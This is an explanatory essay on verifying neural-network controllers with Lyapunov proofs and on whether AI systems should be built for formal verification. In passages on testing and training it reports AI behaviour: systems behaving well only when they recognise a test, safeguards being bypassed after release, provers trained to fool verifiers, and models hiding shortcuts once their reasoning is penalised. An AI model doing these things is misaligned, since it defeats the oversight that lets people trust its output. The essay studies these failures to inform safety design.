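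A verifier can treat noise and model errors as extra bounded inputs. For the lidar drone, independent noise on six rays would raise the number of inputs from 8 to 14, and halving the range of each new input once would multiply the number of boxes by 64. Junnarkar and colleagues proved a result of this kind for a motor whose force could be wrong by up to 25 percent, but their controller measured the pendulum's full state exactly.

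Bae, Roh and Choi (2025), in *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems*, address noise in the observer. From data, they learn a model of the dynamics, an observer, and a function V(z₁, z₂) that compares two runs of that observer. V must satisfy

V̇ ≤ −αV + ρ_u‖u₁ − u₂‖² + ρ_y‖y₁ − y₂‖², V ≥ ε‖z₁ − z₂‖².

If the sensor readings are off by at most μ and there are no other errors, the estimation error eventually stays within μ√(ρ_y/(εα)). With ε = 1, α = 2 and ρ_y = 0.5, this bound is μ/2. An engineer certifying the controller separately needs a bound of this kind. The inequality holds for the learned model, so the real system adds a further error that depends on the model's accuracy. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural KKL Observers* (2026) gives verified bounds on a learned observer's error, but leaves systems with a control input to future work.

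Cameras are harder to handle because no simple formula gives the image for each state. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) adds that it is difficult even to define safety in terms of images. Most recent work therefore puts a renderer, which produces an image from the state, in the control loop and defines the property to be proved in terms of the state. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) derives bounds on each pixel from the geometry of the scene, for images of a cartpole, a pendulum and a two-link arm. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) trains a network to produce one image per state. The paper finds that a wide box of states produces such varied images that the bounds on the action become loose, so it chooses how to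 split the box based on how each split affects the action.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, also let the image vary with physical conditions such as lighting. The verifier splits boxes of states and conditions, so adding pixels increases the computation for each bound but not the number of dimensions to split. On an emergency braking problem with colour images, their procedure settled more than 80 percent of the starting states, either by proving them safe or by finding a failure in the same cell. No earlier method had a result for this problem. The safety proofs apply to real images only to the extent that the renderer reproduces them accurately.

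These camera results concern safety, or reaching a goal, over a limited number of steps. No published method seems to provide a Lyapunov certificate for a controller whose only input is images. The controller of Akinwande and colleagues also has no memory, and a single image usually doesn't show velocity. To prove convergence, one could add an observer and use a renderer as h in the equations of Yang and colleagues, but the verifier would then have to bound the renderings of both the true state and the estimate at every step.

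### Certifying a policy with memory after training

A policy trained from sensor readings to actions often has no separate observer. Instead, it keeps a memory m, a list of numbers that it updates with each reading. A fixed policy of this kind can still be certified in principle, but V has to depend on m as well as the state.

For example, take x′ = x + u with a policy that acts on the previous reading. The memory stores that reading, so m′ = x, and the action is u = −0.5m. No function of x alone can be a certificate. From x = 0 and m = 1, the state moves to −0.5, so any such function rises from zero to a positive value. But

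V = x² − xm + 0.5m²

halves at every step from every starting point. The memory here plays the role that the estimation error played earlier.

The target must also include a memory value that stays fixed while the system rests. If the policy counts its steps, no such value exists, even if x always converges. The engineer then needs a function that is zero whenever x is at its target, whatever the counter's value, which proves only that x converges. The certified region must contain the memory's starting value, usually zero, and every value the memory takes afterwards.

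Such proofs can work on small examples. For systems with polynomial equations, Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025) add a recurrent network's memory to the state and search for V by convex optimization in *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*. They also note that deciding stability is NP-hard in general, even for a controller with one neuron, so no method is likely to be fast in every case.

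Junnarkar and colleagues compare the two approaches most directly. Their controller has two memory variables, and V is a function of these and the pendulum's two state variables. With the controller fixed, training V alone raised the certified area from 8.2 to 10.8, only 14 percent less than the 12.5 they reached by training both. However, they had designed that controller with matrix inequalities and started from the certificate that came with it, and a policy from reinforcement learning has no such certificate.

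Size is the main difficulty for ordinary trained policies. A policy for the lidar drone with 128 memory values would need a V of 132 variables, and halving each variable's range just once would give about 5 × 10³⁹ boxes. The type of network matters less, since alpha-beta-CROWN can already bound residual networks and transformers, as Li and colleagues explain in their tutorial.

The memory m may effectively have fewer dimensions than its length suggests. If it soon settles near some function T(x) of the state, the engineer could learn T and use m − T(x) as the error. A region close to m = T(x) might be narrow enough in most directions that the verifier rarely has to split the region along them. But if the policy starts with an empty memory, m may begin far from T(x), and the proof must also cover the period before it settles.

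An engineer could base a candidate V on a value function, as Long and colleagues do. The value function would have to take both x and m as inputs, which is possible in simulation because the program has access to both. Nobody appears to have published a completed stability proof for a reinforcement learning policy with a memory this large. In joint training, the engineer avoids the problem by choosing the memory in advance. Yang and colleagues use an estimate of the state as the memory, so the lidar drone's controller stores four numbers instead of 128, and the engineer already knows what value each should have.

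## Whether AI systems in general should be designed to be verifiable

Controllers trained for proof are generally easier to prove stable, although better verifiers account for part of the saving. Some people draw a wider lesson from this: developers should build AI systems for verification from the start, instead of training them first and checking them afterwards. The control results support that conclusion only if several other things are true:

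1. Someone can model the system's effects on the world accurately enough for a proof to hold in reality.
2. Someone can write down what counts as safe behaviour as a mathematical condition.
3. A verifier can check that condition on systems of the size people actually use.
4. Training can't produce a system that passes the check without meeting the condition.
5. Designing for proof costs less, or achieves more, than checking and repairing a system that already exists.

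For a drone, the first four are nearly settled before work begins. Engineers know the equations of motion, the state has six or eight variables, the property to prove is essentially one inequality, V(xₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − κ)V(xₜ), and the verifier computes its bounds by fixed rules. A language model that gives advice, writes software and operates other programs has none of these advantages.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

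Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that safety-critical AI systems should come with a guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in that model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't. A Lyapunov proof has the same parts on a small scale, with the dynamics f as the world model and the decrease condition as the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 (no guarantee) to level 10 (a proof short enough for people to read), and consider level 8 the minimum for a strong guarantee. A completed Lyapunov proof would be at level 9.

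Their main argument is that testing can't provide this kind of assurance. Users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation. A system might also recognize a test and behave well only during it. Even without an adversary, testing can easily miss rare failures. The cartpole tree, for example, failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade.

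They also expect proofs to make oversight easier. Regulators and the public can debate a written specification, and rival countries can check a proof without trusting each other. Verification should take less work over time, because developers can reuse specifications and verification methods on new systems but must repeat thorough testing for each one.

However, none of this requires developers to design the AI itself for verification, because they can verify its output instead. Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly leave open how the AI is produced. If the verifier can establish that the system's output meets the specification, the guarantee holds even if nobody understands the network. A large model trained in the usual way could write a short program together with a proof, and the verifier would examine only those. Similarly, in Anderson and colleagues' controller, a proved fallback policy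 took over whenever the network's action might take the system out of the safe set.

### Modelling the world

An obvious objection is that the world is too complex for anyone to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy proved safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

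(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at one in a million, this gives 99.9 percent over 1,000 steps but only 37 percent over a million. The harder problem is knowing ε, because past data tell us little about a model's accuracy in situations without precedent, and Dalrymple and colleagues themselves think we should assume that powerful AI will create such situations. Control engineers have the same problem with learned dynamics, where the error is hardest to bound at states the data don't cover.

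Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't seem to follow, because a plan can also succeed if the AI keeps correcting it, much as a thermostat keeps a room warm without a model of the weather. And for a plan to succeed, the AI's model only has to be accurate about the path the plan takes, while a safety proof has to cover everything that might happen. Even if the AI has an accurate model, it may exist only in the network's weights, where no verifier can use it.

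Finally, they reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, but some approaches assume more than others. A test flight exposes a drone to motor delays and gusts that nobody thought to put in the equations. A proof covers every state in the model but not the effects the model omits, so engineers need both proofs and test flights.

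People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the verifier a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring safety under all of them, much as a robust Lyapunov proof covers any disturbance up to a limit. Choosing the set is difficult. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. If the set includes a pedestrian stepping out at any moment, no policy that drives past a pavement at that speed can be verified as safe. The engineer has to leave some behaviour out of the set to get a useful car, and the proof then depends on pedestrians not behaving that way.

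Even a perfect theory of physics would not settle the matter. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a molecule's toxicity depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws alone. World models are most credible for things people built, such as processors, communications protocols and programs.

### Stating the property

"The drone returns to its target" has an exact meaning that everyone involved can agree on. "The chatbot never gives harmful advice" is much harder to define, because whether advice causes harm can depend on almost any fact about the person who receives it, and people disagree about borderline cases. A developer could instead require that the system never give advice it *believes* to be harmful, but checking this would need a reliable way to read beliefs from a network.

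A simpler measure that usually correlates with harm may stop correlating with it once a system optimizes against the measure. Joint training has a mild version of this problem when it satisfies the Lyapunov conditions by shrinking the certified region. Engineers can detect the shrinkage by calculating the region's volume, but they would have no comparable number for detecting that a definition of harm had left out something important.

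Mistakes also occur in much simpler specifications, and a verifier can then prove the wrong statement. The program that checked the planar aircraft was meant to skip a tiny box around the target but skipped nearly half of the state space. Language models can now help write specifications, but *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that their translations from ordinary language are usually well formed but much less often keep the original meaning.

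This becomes more pressing as proofs get easier to produce. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for a company that sells verification, discuss an Anthropic engineer who had a model formalize a software kit and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real but note that such a run doesn't establish that the code is correct. They think the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing specifications, models and assumptions.

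Proponents have good answers for narrower properties. Dalrymple and colleagues give the examples of a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials and a DNA synthesizer that can't produce certain pathogens. A whole system is also sometimes easier to specify than its parts. For example, an engineer can require that a car not hit anything, even though nobody can define correct object recognition exactly.

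They add that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal objective, so the difficulty isn't unique to theirs. But a mistake in the objective may have different consequences, because a developer who has a proof of the wrong property may stop looking for problems, while one who relies on tests expects to find problems later and keeps looking.

### Size and structure

The proof for the lidar drone, with eight variables, required the verifier to examine 2.7 billion boxes. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token inputs. Most of the stability proofs work by splitting the input space, which is infeasible at that scale.

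Yet proofs about software routinely cover far more inputs than this. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes security proofs for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs cover inputs of up to 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). That is about half a billion bits, so there are about 2 to the power of half a billion possible inputs.

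The proofs can cover so many inputs because ordinary programs have structure. For example, when a loop copies bytes into a block of memory, a proof that any single pass keeps the write position inside the block covers any number of passes, so it holds for inputs of any length. Nobody knows how to find enough structure of this kind in a large trained network.

This is a reason to design AI systems to be verifiable. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest replacing networks, or important parts of them, with ordinary software that an AI writes or that researchers extract from a trained network. The decision trees that copied cartpole policies were a small example, but nobody has written an ordinary program that can do what a large language model does.

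One can check a system's work without understanding the system. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that the rules of chess are far simpler than a policy that plays chess well. A program can instantly check whether a move is legal, however complicated the network that chose it. Checking whether the move is *good* is harder because that depends on what happens later, as do the answers to many safety questions.

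### Training against the check

Certified training works in control because the verified bound is a true limit, so a network that should fail the check can't pass it, although some networks that should pass may fail.

Proof checkers for mathematics and software have the same property. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. Dalrymple and colleagues say the checker can be a few hundred lines of code, which people can inspect even if they can't follow the proof.

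For most of what language models do, no such checker exists, so developers have to train against something less reliable. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used small networks as verifiers. They trained each verifier to predict whether a solution was correct, then trained a "helpful" prover to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept and a "sneaky" one to write incorrect solutions that would fool it. Over several rounds of this training, the verifier became harder to fool. People working under time pressure also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, though making solutions easier to check reduced accuracy somewhat.

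This is the closest counterpart to joint training for language models, and it shows that training for checkability can help people as well as programs. But the same people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on. A prover could not mislead a sound verifier in this way. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that used a fallible signal, in which pressure on a model's written reasoning cut hacking-related terms by 61 percent, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

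A sound proof can still depend on a component that makes mistakes. Dalrymple and colleagues allow specifications in which a neural network decides whether a term such as "injured" applies to a situation. The proof then shows only that the network would not classify the outcome as an injury. A system trained to satisfy that specification might learn to cause injuries the network misses, so the proof would not rule out the harm it was meant to rule out.

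The verifier also can't check that its model matches the machine. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) describes a proof as depending on a property, a model, a set of assumptions and a correspondence with the deployed system. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by interfering with the underlying hardware. They propose extending proofs down to the hardware and monitoring the system in use, with a backup that takes over if the world model turns out to be wrong.

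### Building for proof or checking what exists

Anthropic's result favours checking what already exists. Those 123 libraries were not written to be provable, and Claude, Anthropic's model, patched bugs in some of them before completing the proofs. These patches resemble repairs to a trained controller, where a program changes only the actions that break the proof.

The property was narrow, however. The proofs cover 239 entry points that programmers had already set up for automated crash testing. They show that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on a model of one type of processor and operating system. They don't show that a library computes the right answer. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the field and puts the project at a billion lines of proof, but still isn't confident that a program is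 correct just because someone says it has been verified.

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) makes the opposite case. Its author, a specialist in formal methods, worked alone for five weeks with a group of AI agents on ordinary consumer subscriptions, and built a system verified at every layer from the application down to a chip design. The paper concludes that machine verification, long considered an overhead, is now essential to working at AI speed, because people can't otherwise rely on so much generated work. This is a single case, and the author doesn't claim that others would get the same result.

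Neither project compared the two approaches on the same software, so we can't tell which takes less work. Both became practical because AI can now write proofs, which may weaken the case for designing software to be easy to prove correct. Such design makes sense when a proof takes an expert years, but an awkward program adds much less work if an AI can complete the proof in days. Hansen (2026), in *To save software engineering from LLMs, we need a mainstream verifiable language*, recommends verifying existing software where possible and rewriting the rest, which seems a sensible default.

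There is some evidence for designing AI agents to be verifiable. The usual safeguard is a monitor that blocks unsafe actions as the agent proposes them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey, finds that this is the only kind of formal check in production use, and that it gives guarantees for only one or a few steps. In one study it covers, blocking most of an agent's unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks, and two later benchmarks found a similar pattern. An agent that has never trained with the monitor may have no other way to finish a task when an action is blocked. Training the two together could help, as joint training does when a controller has to change. The survey found no method that was sound, complete, scalable, faithful to the intended meaning and useful all at once.

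Safeguarded AI, the research programme closest to these ideas, has moved away from building special AI. Dalrymple led it at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. The programme had planned to fund a team to develop the machine learning that its workflow needed, but in November 2025 it cancelled that part and focused on tools for specification and proof instead. ARIA (2025) explained that frontier models were improving so fast that many of the capabilities now seemed likely to arrive soon by default. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists cybersecurity and microelectronics as the likely first applications. In both fields, engineers can often write both the model and the specification.
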